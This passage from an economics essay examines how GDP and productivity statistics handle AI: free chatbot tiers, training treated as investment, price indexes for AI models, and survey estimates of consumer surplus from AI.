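TFP growth of the economy = sum over industries of (industry output / GDP) × industry TFP growth

The provider is missing $25 of output and the designer is missing $25 of input. Once weighted, the two errors cancel.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of errors for AI that firms pay for. A firm that rents a model through the cloud uses capital that someone else owns. Statisticians record the income from that capital under the provider and the user's payment as an ordinary purchase. Industry figures therefore make AI capital look more concentrated among its producers than it is, but the total is about right, at least until providers earn profits well above a normal return.

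Most AI production nets out of GDP as an intermediate good. Korinek and McKelvey consider this a defect because it hides how fast the AI sector is growing, and they propose a separate "AI GDP" to track the sector. For measuring aggregate productivity, however, the netting out is reassuring.

The errors cancel only if the user's output has a market price. When a council clerk uses a free chatbot to process twice as many forms, recorded output does not rise, because statisticians value most government output at the cost of producing it. Nakamura and colleagues leave the government sector out of their productivity estimates for this reason. The AI company's inputs still count in the business sector, so business TFP comes out too low. Recorded output also misses the gain when firms use AI to improve quality without raising prices and the deflator does not capture the improvement.

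It is uncertain how much free use takes place at work, partly because people may use the same account for work and personal tasks. Coyle and Poquiz report that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that surveys covering AI usually record whether a firm uses it, not how much. Nakamura and colleagues divide free AI between firms and households with the method they use for other online content. They start with surveys up to 2016 in which people reported how much of their time online was for work and how much was personal, then update those shares using British survey data and their own judgement. By that method, households account for less than half of free digital content. People probably use chatbots differently from websites, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that their GDP estimates are very sensitive to the split. If the household share were half, the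 missing output would be half of what the full cost of the free tier suggests.

### Training costs

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Working from audited documents, Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the year's loss at about $38.5 billion. Neither the $21 billion gap between spending and revenue nor the loss measures the value of output that OpenAI gave away. The loss is $17.5 billion larger than the gap, so much of it is not the cost of producing anything. A large part of the spending also went on developing models, which statisticians and company accountants treat differently.

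Business accountants deduct research and development (R&D) from revenue as a running expense. US statisticians did the same until 2013, when BEA began to treat R&D as investment because research, like a building or a machine, brings benefits for years. Moylan and Okubo (2020) recount this change in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*. BEA had published its first experimental R&D account in 1994, and the international guidelines for national accounts began to classify R&D as investment in 2008.

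When a firm does research for its own use, statisticians now add the value of that research to the firm's output and to national investment. Few firms sell their research, so there is seldom a price to use, and statisticians value it at what it cost. They include the cost of failed projects, on the assumption that the successful ones earn enough to cover the failures.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 million from sales and spends $12 million on serving its users and $20 million on training its next model. Its accountants report a loss of $22 million. Statisticians record output of $30 million ($10 million of sales plus $20 million of investment) against inputs of $32 million. Only $2 million of the loss, the amount by which the cost of serving users exceeds sales, is missing from recorded output.

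Highfill and colleagues at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) write that the agency treats the research behind AI algorithms as capital spending. In their example, a telephone company spends $50 on AI research and $50 on building an application for its own use. The full $100 enters GDP as investment, although the company sells neither.

Brookings argues instead that current accounting rules make firms expense most of the cost of building models, so statisticians record less investment than takes place. This is right for company accounts, and for prompt libraries and new working routines, which the national accounts do not treat as assets. For research and software, BEA's own description is more reliable.

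BEA's figures may not capture all of the training. They come mainly from the US National Science Foundation's surveys of R&D spending. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that these surveys have not consistently included questions about AI since 2019, and that no product category in the accounts covers AI alone. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how much of the industry's training spending BEA has recorded as investment. Bontadini and colleagues argue that when firms rent computing to build something durable, statisticians often record the rent as an ordinary purchase. Most training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic use rented computing, so BEA could be missing a large amount of investment, unless the companies include the rent in the research spending they report.

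Training data are a smaller gap. The 2025 edition of the international guidelines recommends that statisticians also count data that organisations collect and curate for their own use as investment, but BEA's estimates of this investment are still experimental, according to its *Research Spotlight*. If the surveys missed all the training in the example, recorded output would be $22 million too low instead of $2 million. The extra $20 million would be missing investment, unrelated to what users pay.

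Analysts who can see only an AI company's total computing bill have to estimate how much of it went to serving users rather than research. Korinek and McKelvey found little evidence on the division, so they assumed an equal split. If that split is right, treating the whole bill as the cost of serving users doubles the measured amount of service.

When training is treated as investment, its cost still enters the productivity figures, because the model becomes part of the capital stock and counts as an input for as long as it is in use. If the $20 million model lasts two years, it adds roughly $10 million a year to inputs, on top of the $12 million for running it. Revenue of $10 million then falls $12 million short of the full cost, compared with $2 million short of running costs alone. It is a matter of judgement whether the extra $10 million is output that users received for nothing or an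 investment that earned a poor return. Because "underpriced" leaves development costs aside, *c* in the formula covers running costs only.

### Users in other countries

ChatGPT has more than three times as many weekly users as the United States has adults, so most of them must live elsewhere.

When a student in India uses the free version, the service is an unrecorded US export. Recorded US output is too low by the cost of serving the student, just as it would be for a student in Ohio, so *q* in the formula should include the company's free users in every country. The benefit, however, goes to the student in India, and a survey that asks Americans what ChatGPT is worth to them covers only a minority of the users whom US labour and capital serve. Recorded Indian consumption and imports are too low by the same amount, so Indian GDP is correct.

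The location of the data centre makes little difference to the error. Suppose that the AI company in the $1,000 million economy rents its $10 million of computing from a data centre in Ireland. All the domestic inputs can then make other goods, worth $1,000 million. But the computing is now an import, and the company has no sales to offset it, so recorded GDP is $990 million. Valued at cost, the free service would add $10 million and bring GDP back to $1,000 million. The error is still 1 percent, and it falls on the country where the AI company is resident, while Ireland records an ordinary export.

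Statisticians are unlikely to find this trade in other data. About half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, but it is unclear how that translates into the sales and profits companies report in each country. Cloud providers move work between sites, so often neither the customer nor the statistician can tell where the computing took place. Recent international guidance, which Bontadini and colleagues cite, therefore advises statisticians to record cross-border cloud services according to the payments companies make, which leaves out free users abroad.

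### Services paid for by advertisers or other customers

Advertising so far covers only a small part of the cost of ChatGPT's free tier, but it could come to cover more. Nakamura and colleagues analyse advertising with the example of a soap maker that buys advertising space from an AI company. Suppose the soap maker's advertising covers the cost of the chatbot in the $1,000 million economy, and the soap maker keeps the rest of its marketing unchanged. The AI company's productivity now looks normal, but the soap maker has bought $10 million more of intermediate inputs. If it absorbs the expense, its value added falls by $10 million and GDP is $990 million. If it raises its prices instead, households spend $1,000 million, but the price index also rises, so real output is still about $990 million. In both cases, household consumption omits the chatbot's answers, and the shortfall appears in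 the soap industry instead of the AI industry.

Nakamura and colleagues treat the arrangement as barter, in which households receive answers worth $10 million and hand over attention and personal data worth the same. This raises GDP by $10 million, but it also gives businesses a new input worth $10 million, so the business sector's value added does not change in money terms. Business TFP improves only to the extent that answers become cheaper relative to people's attention, as they have over time. They apply the same method to free versions of chatbots, which they regard as marketing for the paid versions.

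The formula and the barter method therefore make different assumptions about what a free user gives in return. If investors cover the cost and the user gives nothing, the whole of (*c* − *p*)*q* is missing from business output. If the user provides attention and data in exchange, statisticians have missed an input as well as an output, and the error in the level of business TFP is smaller than the formula implies. A free user who sees no advertisements gives up little attention, but the company may still value the conversation as data or the chance that the user will subscribe. Their value is unknown, which is one reason the formula gives an upper estimate for free services that benefit their provider.

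Paying customers can close the gap more directly. Suppose the company spends half of the chatbot's $10 million cost on serving subscribers, who together pay $10 million, and half on serving free users. Recorded output is then $1,000 million and TFP is correct. The formula gives the right total only if it sums (*c* − *p*)*q* over all of a company's customers, including those who pay more than they cost. On this basis, OpenAI had no shortfall in 2025, because its revenue exceeded its whole inference bill.

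That conclusion is weaker than it looks. A company needs a margin on its subscriptions to earn back what it spent on research, and statisticians already count the resulting models as capital. The same dollar cannot both repay the cost of a model and pay for the free tier, so if most of the margin is a return on research, subscribers have not paid for the free tier. But if the company would have spent just as much on research without a free tier, its subscribers have in effect funded it. The accounts do not show which description is right, and the company's managers might not know either.

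### Time at home

Households also produce things for themselves, and AI changes how long that takes. Suppose a woman used to spend two hours writing a letter to her landlord and now spends 20 minutes on it with a chatbot. Statisticians never counted her two hours as labour or her letter as output, so saving 100 minutes changes neither recorded output nor recorded hours. If she spends the saved time on paid work, it adds to both, but if she spends it with her children, the statistics don't change.

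The time saved is a real benefit, but it is separate from the $10 million of missing output in the example, which is the cost of running the service. Saving time is much of the reason users would pay for a chatbot, so the $30 million they say the service is worth already includes that benefit. Adding a value for time to such an estimate would count it twice.

AI can also move work out of the market. In *AI, household time, and productivity* (2026), Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell apply the third-party criterion, under which an activity is production if someone could in principle pay another person to do it. Writing a letter to a landlord, filling in a tax form and teaching a child algebra all qualify. If the woman used to pay an advice service $60 for the letter and now writes it herself with a free chatbot, recorded consumption falls by $60. The adviser's hour also drops out of recorded labour,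 at least until the adviser finds other work.

The effect on recorded productivity depends on the work that leaves the market. If the adviser moves to a job where an hour also produces $60, recorded output recovers, and only the cost of running the chatbot is missing. If the new job produces $40 an hour, recorded output per hour falls, although the tenant has the same letter. Coyle and colleagues warn that innovations can appear to reduce productivity in this way because statisticians measure only the market side adequately. They describe the reverse effect in the 1970s and 1980s, when women moved into paid jobs and sometimes paid other people for work they had done at home, which raised measured productivity growth.

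The scope for such shifts has grown. Eight categories of US services that people could provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, made up about 11 percent of employment outside farming in 1990 and 15.7 percent in 2025. But most of that work is physical, and chatbots are of limited use for it. Coyle and colleagues compare data on how people use Google's Gemini with a US survey of how people spend their time. Education, household management and dealing with banks or public services make up a larger share of Gemini conversations than of people's time, while cooking and housework make up a smaller share. Government forms and other civic obligations are especially overrepresented in the conversations. The market work most exposed to free AI is therefore probably tutoring, advice and help with paperwork, which are much smaller than childcare or restaurants.

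Some countries publish separate accounts of household production, which could in principle include the letter. According to Brookings, these accounts value unpaid work by the hours people put in. The woman's letter would count as two hours of labour if she wrote it alone and twenty minutes if she used a chatbot, so household production would appear to fall by five-sixths for the same letter.

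## Measuring AI prices when quality changes fast

For AI that people pay for, real output is spending divided by a price index, the deflator. If spending doubles in a year and the index falls by 10 percent, real output grows 2.2-fold (2 / 0.9). If the index falls by 90 percent instead, real output grows 20-fold. Published estimates of the annual fall in AI prices run from 7 to 94 percent, so the measured growth of real AI output depends far more on the choice of deflator than on the spending data.

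### Why the usual method misses improvements

US statisticians price consumer software by the matched-model method, following the price of the same item from month to month and replacing it only when it disappears. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain why this used to work in a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*. When a new version of a program came out, shops discounted the old one, and competition kept the discount close to the value of the new features. The index recorded the discount as a fall in price, so it captured the improvement without a separate measure of quality. This no longer works for subscriptions that update continuously, because there is no old version to discount.

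A matched-model price index can also record heavier use of a bundled AI feature as inflation. Suppose subscribers use an assistant 25 percent more, and the company raises the plan's price from $20 to $25 to cover the extra computing. The index shows 25 percent inflation and no growth in real output, although the whole increase paid for extra use.

Unmeasured improvements in AI may already have affected official price figures. The official price index for household software fell about 5 percent a year for decades, then rose about 20 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73 percent. AI is only part of the reason. The index also covers flash drives, whose prices rose about 70 percent while data centres were buying up memory, and Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a quarter of the index's increase to storage products. They estimate that correcting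 for these products and for better AI could offset well over half of the increase, but only under one of their assumptions about quality.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much of the fall in AI prices the matched-model method misses. He collected 21,024 posted API prices and built two indexes for January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price varies with quality, then tracks the price of a given quality over time.

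The average posted price in Zhu's data rose slightly. The whole quality-adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. A matched-model index cannot record these declines, because a new model has no earlier price to compare with. From January to July 2026, even the hedonic index did not fall.

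### From electricity to "AI GDP"

A simpler way to hold quality fixed is to sort models into tiers by capability and record the lowest price in each tier every month. The cheapest model can change from month to month, but the capability stays the same.

Suppose the cheapest basic model costs $1 per million tokens in January and $0.80 in February, while the cheapest advanced model goes from $10 to $7. If buyers spend equal amounts on the two tiers, the index falls about 25 percent. If the index falls another 20 percent in March, it stands at 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent of its January level. Multiplying monthly changes like this is called chaining. If a still stronger tier appears in February, it joins the index in March, once it has prices for two months.

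Korinek and McKelvey use an index of this kind to estimate the real output of the US AI sector. They work out how many hours AI chips ran from the electricity that AI data centres use, the power draw of each type of chip and its share of the chips in use. They then multiply those hours by each chip's rental price, which puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

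They then apply their equal split between inference and training, and deflate each half separately. For inference, they use the lowest price in each capability tier on the OpenRouter marketplace. The price per token falls about 35-fold a year, or 97 percent. But answers get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer falls about 16-fold, or 94 percent. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds a year.

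The last step treats the AI sector as separate from the rest of the economy, selling to it and buying electricity and labour from it. Korinek and McKelvey value inference at 1.5 times its computing cost to allow for AI companies' margins.

| Part of AI GDP, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research and training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

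AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in money terms and by about 2,660 percent in real terms. At 2023 prices, AI output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is a better measure of how far prices fell than of value.

The estimate includes free use because it starts from computing. A chip uses the same electricity whether or not the user pays, so the woman's letter to her landlord is in the total, at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind it. It is hard to tell how much of the total is free use, however. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services in 2025 at $72 billion, less than half the estimate of $164 billion for the United States alone. Free chatbots explain some of the difference, and so, presumably, does the AI that companies such as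 Google and Meta run inside their own products. Errors in the assumed margin or the equal split between inference and training would also contribute.

### Why the indexes disagree

Bontadini and colleagues built another index from the launch prices of 21 leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. They divided each price by the model's score on a capability index from Epoch AI and excluded two outliers from the trend. *The Price of Progress* instead tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score and reports that this cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Nakamura and colleagues use a different index to value free AI.

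| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall in price | Real output if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The same models over time | 7% | 2.2-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted | Leading models at launch | 24.5% | 2.6-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted | The same, divided by capability | 38.5% | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listed models at equal capability | 40% | 3.3-fold |
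| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given benchmark score | 80–90% | 10- to 20-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier | 94% | 33-fold |

The estimates cover different periods and describe different buyers. The last two describe a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu's hedonic index gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. Weighting prices by use, which he could do for 56 models with 2025 usage data, raised the estimated annual decline from 86 to 95 percent. Buyers seem to move to cheaper models, though these data cover only one marketplace for one year.

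The measure of quality matters just as much. Epoch AI's capability index has no natural zero, because its scale comes from setting one model at about 130 and another at 150. Dividing prices by the index treats the second model as 15 percent better. Had Epoch AI set the same two models at 30 and 50, the second would look 67 percent better and the quality-adjusted price would appear to fall faster. Shifting the scale does not change the result of Zhu's hedonic method.

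The index still depends on the benchmarks used to measure quality. Zhu suspected that some developers had trained their models on questions from six of the ten main benchmarks, so he recalculated the index without those six. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but under one of his methods the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59 to 32 percent. A price index depends on the gaps between models' quality scores, which can change a great deal even when the ranking doesn't.

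Tokens are also an unreliable unit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while a newer model needed about 5 million in December. The cost of reaching that score fell only about 3-fold because the newer model's price per token was higher. Zhu tried to track the price of a completed task over time but could not establish whether it rose or fell, because he had token counts from only one summer.

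### An upper bound on missing growth

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final output. They present these numbers as an upper bound.

A rough calculation for 2024 gives a result of the same size, but because prices fell so fast, the result depends heavily on which year's prices set the weights. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023. At 2023 prices, the sector's growth of 2,600 percent adds about 4 points to GDP growth. At 2024 prices, it adds only about 0.35 points, because AI had become so cheap that all of 2023's output would have cost less than $4 billion. The Fisher formula averages the two calculations and gives about 2 points.

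The larger reason to treat the numbers as a bound is that most AI is an intermediate input, so any gain from a better model already appears in the sales or costs of the firms that use it. Adding the model's improvement separately would count that gain twice, unless the price indexes for those firms' products also miss it. Household subscriptions do enter GDP directly, but they are less than 0.01 percent of GDP. Even with a 94 percent annual fall in price, leaving out the improvement would lower measured GDP growth by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

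Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what users gain. A post on the blog Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little beyond it. For example, a tenant who needs a chatbot to write one letter gains little if it can now also solve research mathematics. Korinek and McKelvey accept that current mismeasurement is too small to change headline figures much, but they are concerned about a future in which AI replaces workers on a large scale.

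### New goods

Price indexes have particular trouble with new products. In the earlier example, the most that each of five people would pay for a chatbot ranged from $40 down to $5. If a company launches the chatbot at $20, three of them buy it, and two of them pay less than they were willing to. The index records no change in the month of the launch, because statisticians begin following the price at $20.

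Economists can correct for this by assigning the new good a price for the period before it was sold, just high enough that nobody would have bought it. Here that price is a little over $40, so the index would fall by about half. The correction counts part of consumer surplus as real output. It applies to any new product that people pay for, so it differs from counting a free service.

Statisticians can also be slow to add new products to price indexes. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, who estimated that leaving out mobile phones made official US telephone inflation about 2.3 percentage points a year too high. Their own index handles later price falls well but leaves out the gain from a new tier's arrival, so a model that can do something no earlier model could do at any price adds nothing to the index in its first month.

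### When AI replaces a lawyer

AI sometimes takes over work that people used to pay for. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a basic will, which fell in price from $400 to $150 over 30 years and could now cost about $0.50 in tokens.

Suppose lawyers sell households 100 wills at $150 each and handle 10 court cases at $5,000 each, for a total of $65,000. The next year everyone uses AI for the wills and spends $50 on tokens, so lawyers' receipts fall to $50,000. The price index for legal services follows what lawyers charge for court cases, which has not changed, so recorded real output of legal services falls by 23 percent even though households still have 100 wills and 10 court cases. An index that treated the AI will as the same product at a lower price would have recorded a fall in price and no fall in output.

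If the lawyers who drafted the wills find other work that earns $15,000, recorded output returns to about $65,000 with nearly the same inputs, so measured TFP barely changes. But the economy now produces everything it did before plus $15,000 of new services, a 23 percent gain that does not appear in the statistics.

SemiAnalysis adds that surveys of lawyers might even show prices rising, because lawyers are left with only the difficult work. In the example, the average fee rises from $591 to $5,000. A matched-model index avoids that mistake by comparing the same service in both years, but it still shows no fall in price.

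The official index of what US households pay for legal services rose from 108 in 2021 to 138 in 2025 (FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures*). This is weak evidence of hidden output, since lawyers may have raised their fees. BEA (2026) has since replaced the consumer price index behind this series, because it had become erratic, with a composite of producer prices for legal services. The new source should be more stable, but it also tracks what lawyers charge, so it still excludes a will drafted by a chatbot.

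The argument is much weaker when the buyer is a business. If a firm replaces a $10,000 human resources service with $10 of tokens, GDP does not change, because the service was an intermediate input and the $9,990 the firm saves raises its own value added. SemiAnalysis, which gives this example, mistakenly concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. The provider's staff can do other work, so the productivity gain appears in the figures. The same applies to a lawyer's memo for a company, and the missing output comes mainly from services that households buy. Governments are also an exception because their output is mostly measured at cost, so an agency's recorded output falls when it replaces a bought memo with tokens.

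SemiAnalysis also counts work that nobody used to buy. When the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people order reviews they would not have bought at the old price. Each of these extra reviews is worth somewhere between $2 and $2,000 to its buyer, so valuing them all at $2,000 would be a mistake. If the reviews are useful to a firm, their value will appear in its own sales or costs, while the value to households is consumer surplus.

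SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could substantially help with or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in labour. This figure measures exposure to AI, not missing output. Most of the evidence SemiAnalysis has collected suggests that AI helps workers rather than replacing them.

### What a better index could repair

Price measurement is fairly straightforward to fix for AI that households pay for. The economists Christos Makridis and Brynjolfsson, writing for Brookings, propose that statisticians use benchmark scores and reliability measures to adjust software prices, and that AI companies report how much customers use their services. Usage data would help with the weights, which Zhu could not find in public sources for most of his sample. Statisticians would also have to publish how they chose the benchmarks, since that choice can halve the measured fall in prices.

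Treating a will drafted by AI as the same product as one drafted by a lawyer takes more judgement, because a lawyer gives advice and is liable for mistakes. In SemiAnalysis's view, the strongest evidence that AI can do a job would be a successful defence of its work in court or an insurer's willingness to cover it, and it has not yet seen either. If the AI version were worse and statisticians treated the two as identical, part of the fall in price they recorded would be a fall in quality.

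A better deflator would also raise recorded TFP by less than it raised output. Developing a model counts as investment, so a price index that fell faster would increase real investment in the year of development. In later years it would increase the capital input that statisticians subtract to calculate TFP, which would reverse some of the early gain.

But if the 100 households write their wills on free accounts, there is no AI spending to deflate, and statisticians would first have to impute a value to the service.

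## Estimates of the consumer surplus from AI chatbots

Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so researchers can't use spending to measure what the service is worth to them. Researchers can instead offer them money to stop using it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen did this for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and in April 2026 they estimated the consumer surplus of American AI users at $172 billion a year. By comparison, OpenAI's free tier cost about $4 billion to run worldwide in 2025.

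### One offer per person

In March 2026, the Stanford team surveyed 2,000 American adults who had used generative AI and analysed 1,908 of the responses. The main question was whether the respondent would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and every other AI tool for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no.

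The answers measure willingness to accept (WTA), and subscribers' answers are already net of the fee. A subscriber who gets $50 of value a month from a $20 monthly plan would save the $20 by giving it up, so their consumer surplus is $30 and they should accept any offer above that.

The team then fitted a logit, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no choices:

Probability of accepting *p* dollars = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

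Λ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the answers. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, going from $10 to $20 changes the input to Λ by the same amount as going from $100 to $200. The median WTA, the offer that half of users would accept, is exp(−α/β). The mean WTA is the area under the demand curve, which shows the share of users who would rather keep AI than accept each amount up to $500.

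An earlier estimate, a mean of $98, is the area under a curve showing the share of users who refused each amount offered to give up AI. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* lists this share for seven offers up to $400. For example, 42.1 percent refused $20 and 28.4 percent refused $55. On average, about 35 percent would keep AI at offers between those amounts, so this $35 range adds about $12 to the mean.

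| Stretch of offers | Share refusing, from lower to higher offer | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 100% to 42.1% | $9.50 |
| $20 to $55 | 42.1% to 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $55 to $150 | 28.4% to 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $150 to $400 | 27.5% to 12.2% | $49.60 |
| Total | | $98.00 |

The first row combines four offers. Joining the observed shares with straight lines gives the published estimate of $98, half of which comes from the interval between the two highest offers.

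### From the average user to $172 billion

In the March 2026 survey the mean was $124.50 a month. The team multiplied it by an estimate of 115.3 million American users and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion

| Period | Users (millions) | Mean value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82.3 | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 98.8 | $98 | $116 billion |
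| March 2026 | 115.3 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | more than 122 | slightly below $124.50 | $183 billion |

Collis and Brynjolfsson presented the 2024 estimate in a newspaper article, excerpted by Marginal Revolution, that compared it with about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI. The first two rows use the same $98 value per user, not two separate measurements, so all of the growth from $97 billion to $116 billion comes from the larger number of users. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, while the April 2026 paper attributes the $98 to July 2025.

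The July 2026 figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks the estimate over time. The value per user had fallen a little since March, so the rise from $172 billion to $183 billion came from new users. At the March value of $124.50, $183 billion would imply 122 million users, so the estimate must be based on somewhat more users than that.

The estimated rise of almost 50 percent in consumer surplus between July 2025 and March 2026 is probably too large. The team took its user counts from surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and for July 2025 it used the 48 percent usage rate from February. By August, the rate in those surveys had reached 55 percent. At that rate, the July 2025 surplus would have been about $133 billion, and the increase to March 2026 about 30 percent. The team also applied the usage rates only to people aged 18 to 64, so both totals leave out older users.

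### Most of the total comes from a minority of users

Half of the users in the March 2026 survey would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The mean amount is eleven times as large because some users want far more. The reported mean and median imply a β of about 0.41. On a curve with that β, 29 percent of users would refuse $100 to give up AI for a month, and they account for more than nine-tenths of the consumer surplus.

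The estimate therefore depends on the top end of the curve, where the data are thinnest. Each offer went to roughly 270 people, and 12 percent of those offered $500, or just over 30 people, refused. The fitted curve predicts that 17 or 18 percent would refuse, so it seems to overstate the number of users with very high valuations.

The $500 cap lowers the estimate. The team counts no one's valuation as more than $500 and calls this conservative, which is fair if the people who refused $500 would really have turned it down. But with β below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the average valuation would be infinite without a cap, and raising the cap always raises the average. A $1,000 cap would raise it from $124.50 to about $200. The choice of cap affects the $172 billion estimate more than any change in AI between the two surveys did.

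If every user had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. That is not a better estimate of total surplus, since people who value AI highly should count for more. However, Brynjolfsson and Collis used the median in their earlier work on Facebook to limit the influence of extreme answers. Using the median for AI would cut their estimate by nine-tenths.

The April 2026 paper gives two figures for the July 2025 median, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in parts of the text. The raw shares that Collis lists fit $3.39 better, because 50.6 percent of users refused $3 and 46.5 percent refused $7, which puts the median a little above $3. The median therefore rose by a factor of about 3.4 between the surveys, not by the factor of five that the team mentions.

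Other surveys by the same researchers give very different medians. In a December 2024 survey of 502 people, the median for giving up all AI tools was 52 cents. In a much larger survey in December 2024 and March 2025, the median for giving up ChatGPT alone was $25 a month, which Brynjolfsson compares to the value of eating bananas or going to the museum. Nobody should need more money to give up one AI tool than to give up all of them. The samples were different, but a 48-fold gap suggests that small changes in who answers or how researchers ask can change the median a great deal.

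### Imaginary money and professional respondents

None of the respondents in the AI surveys had to give anything up. In the work on Facebook, by contrast, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200, checked whether that person logged in over the next 30 days, and paid only those who stayed away. According to Collis, Facebook valuations with real stakes were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. If chatbots were similar, the surplus would be far more than $172 billion.

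That ratio may not hold for chatbots, because leaving Facebook for a month cuts a person off from friends who stay, while a chatbot user can go back to a search engine. People who refused a hypothetical $500 also gave up no money, and some of them might accept a real payment. Because the mean depends heavily on those refusals, real payments could lower it even if they raised the median.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The team set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but 56 percent of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer online surveys for money may use AI more than other users do. In his talk, Brynjolfsson lists further problems with such panels, including "professional respondents", false identities and people who let AI write their answers. The Stanford team screened for bots and included a made-up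 AI tool in the survey, which no respondent claimed to use.

The share of paid subscribers is a useful check on the panel. In the survey, 25.5 percent of respondents said they had a paid subscription, but in the card data only 2.9 percent of consumers paid for AI in April 2026. Part of the difference is that the survey covers only AI users. Since 56 percent of adults use AI, the survey implies that about 14 percent of all adults have a paid subscription, which is still nearly five times the share in the card data.

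The team told respondents to answer yes if their employer paid for the subscription, and nearly half of them used AI for work. Respondents could also answer yes for any AI tool, such as an image generator or an assistant inside office software, while the card data cover four companies. These differences could explain much of the remaining gap, though there are no figures on how much. The rest would have to come from the panel's members being unusually keen users of AI.

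The total is the panel's average value multiplied by a count of all users, so it is too high if the panel has a larger share of frequent users than the 115 million do. Frequent users' median value is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Having too many subscribers in the panel would matter little in itself, since a subscription is associated with a median value only $2.90 a month higher once other characteristics are held constant.

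The $172 billion includes some benefits from AI use at work that GDP already counts. Someone who uses AI to write reports for her job would want compensation for going without it for a month, because of the extra effort or the risk of falling behind, but her employer's sales already include much of what AI adds to her work. The single question about giving up all AI tools cannot separate this benefit from the value of personal uses, such as help with a letter to a landlord.

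The last step, multiplying by 12, is also uncertain. The Stanford team suggests that people might require more than 12 times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. But in earlier hypothetical-choice experiments about Facebook, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the value of a year was closer to 10 times the value of a month. With a multiplier of 10, the surplus for March 2026 would be about $144 billion.

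### How GDP-B turns surplus into growth

In the 2025 journal article that introduced GDP-B, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, with Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, set out two ways to convert valuations like these into a growth rate. They demonstrate both with Facebook, which did not exist in 2003 and had 202 million American users in 2017. The median user wanted $42.17 to give it up for a month, or $506 a year.

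The simpler method adds the payments to GDP. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the result total income, which is the money people would need to be as well off without the free good as they are with it.

GDP-B growth = (total income in the later year / total income in the earlier year) / GDP deflator

US GDP was $11.51 trillion in 2003, before Facebook existed. In 2017 it was $19.39 trillion, and valuing Facebook at $506 for each of 202 million users adds $102 billion. After removing price changes, GDP plus Facebook's value grew 29.50 percent over the 14 years, while GDP alone grew 28.82 percent. Including Facebook therefore raises measured growth by 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 a year.

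The second method gives the free good a reservation price for the period before it existed, as economists do for new products that people pay for. Let *r* be the reservation price, *w* the value to the median user, *n* the number of users, and *Y* GDP in the earlier year, all in the later year's dollars. The new free good then adds

(*r* − *w*)*n* / [*Y*(1 + *P*)]

to real growth, where *P* is the change in the GDP deflator relative to consumer prices and is usually close to 1. The expression is therefore roughly half of (*r* − *w*)*n* as a share of GDP. That half is a triangle of consumer surplus.

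For Facebook, the reservation price is $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,790 in 2017 dollars. Subtracting $506 and multiplying by 202 million users gives $462 billion. Divided by a denominator of about $30 trillion, that is 1.54 percentage points over the 14 years, or 0.11 points a year, which is the top of the article's reported range.

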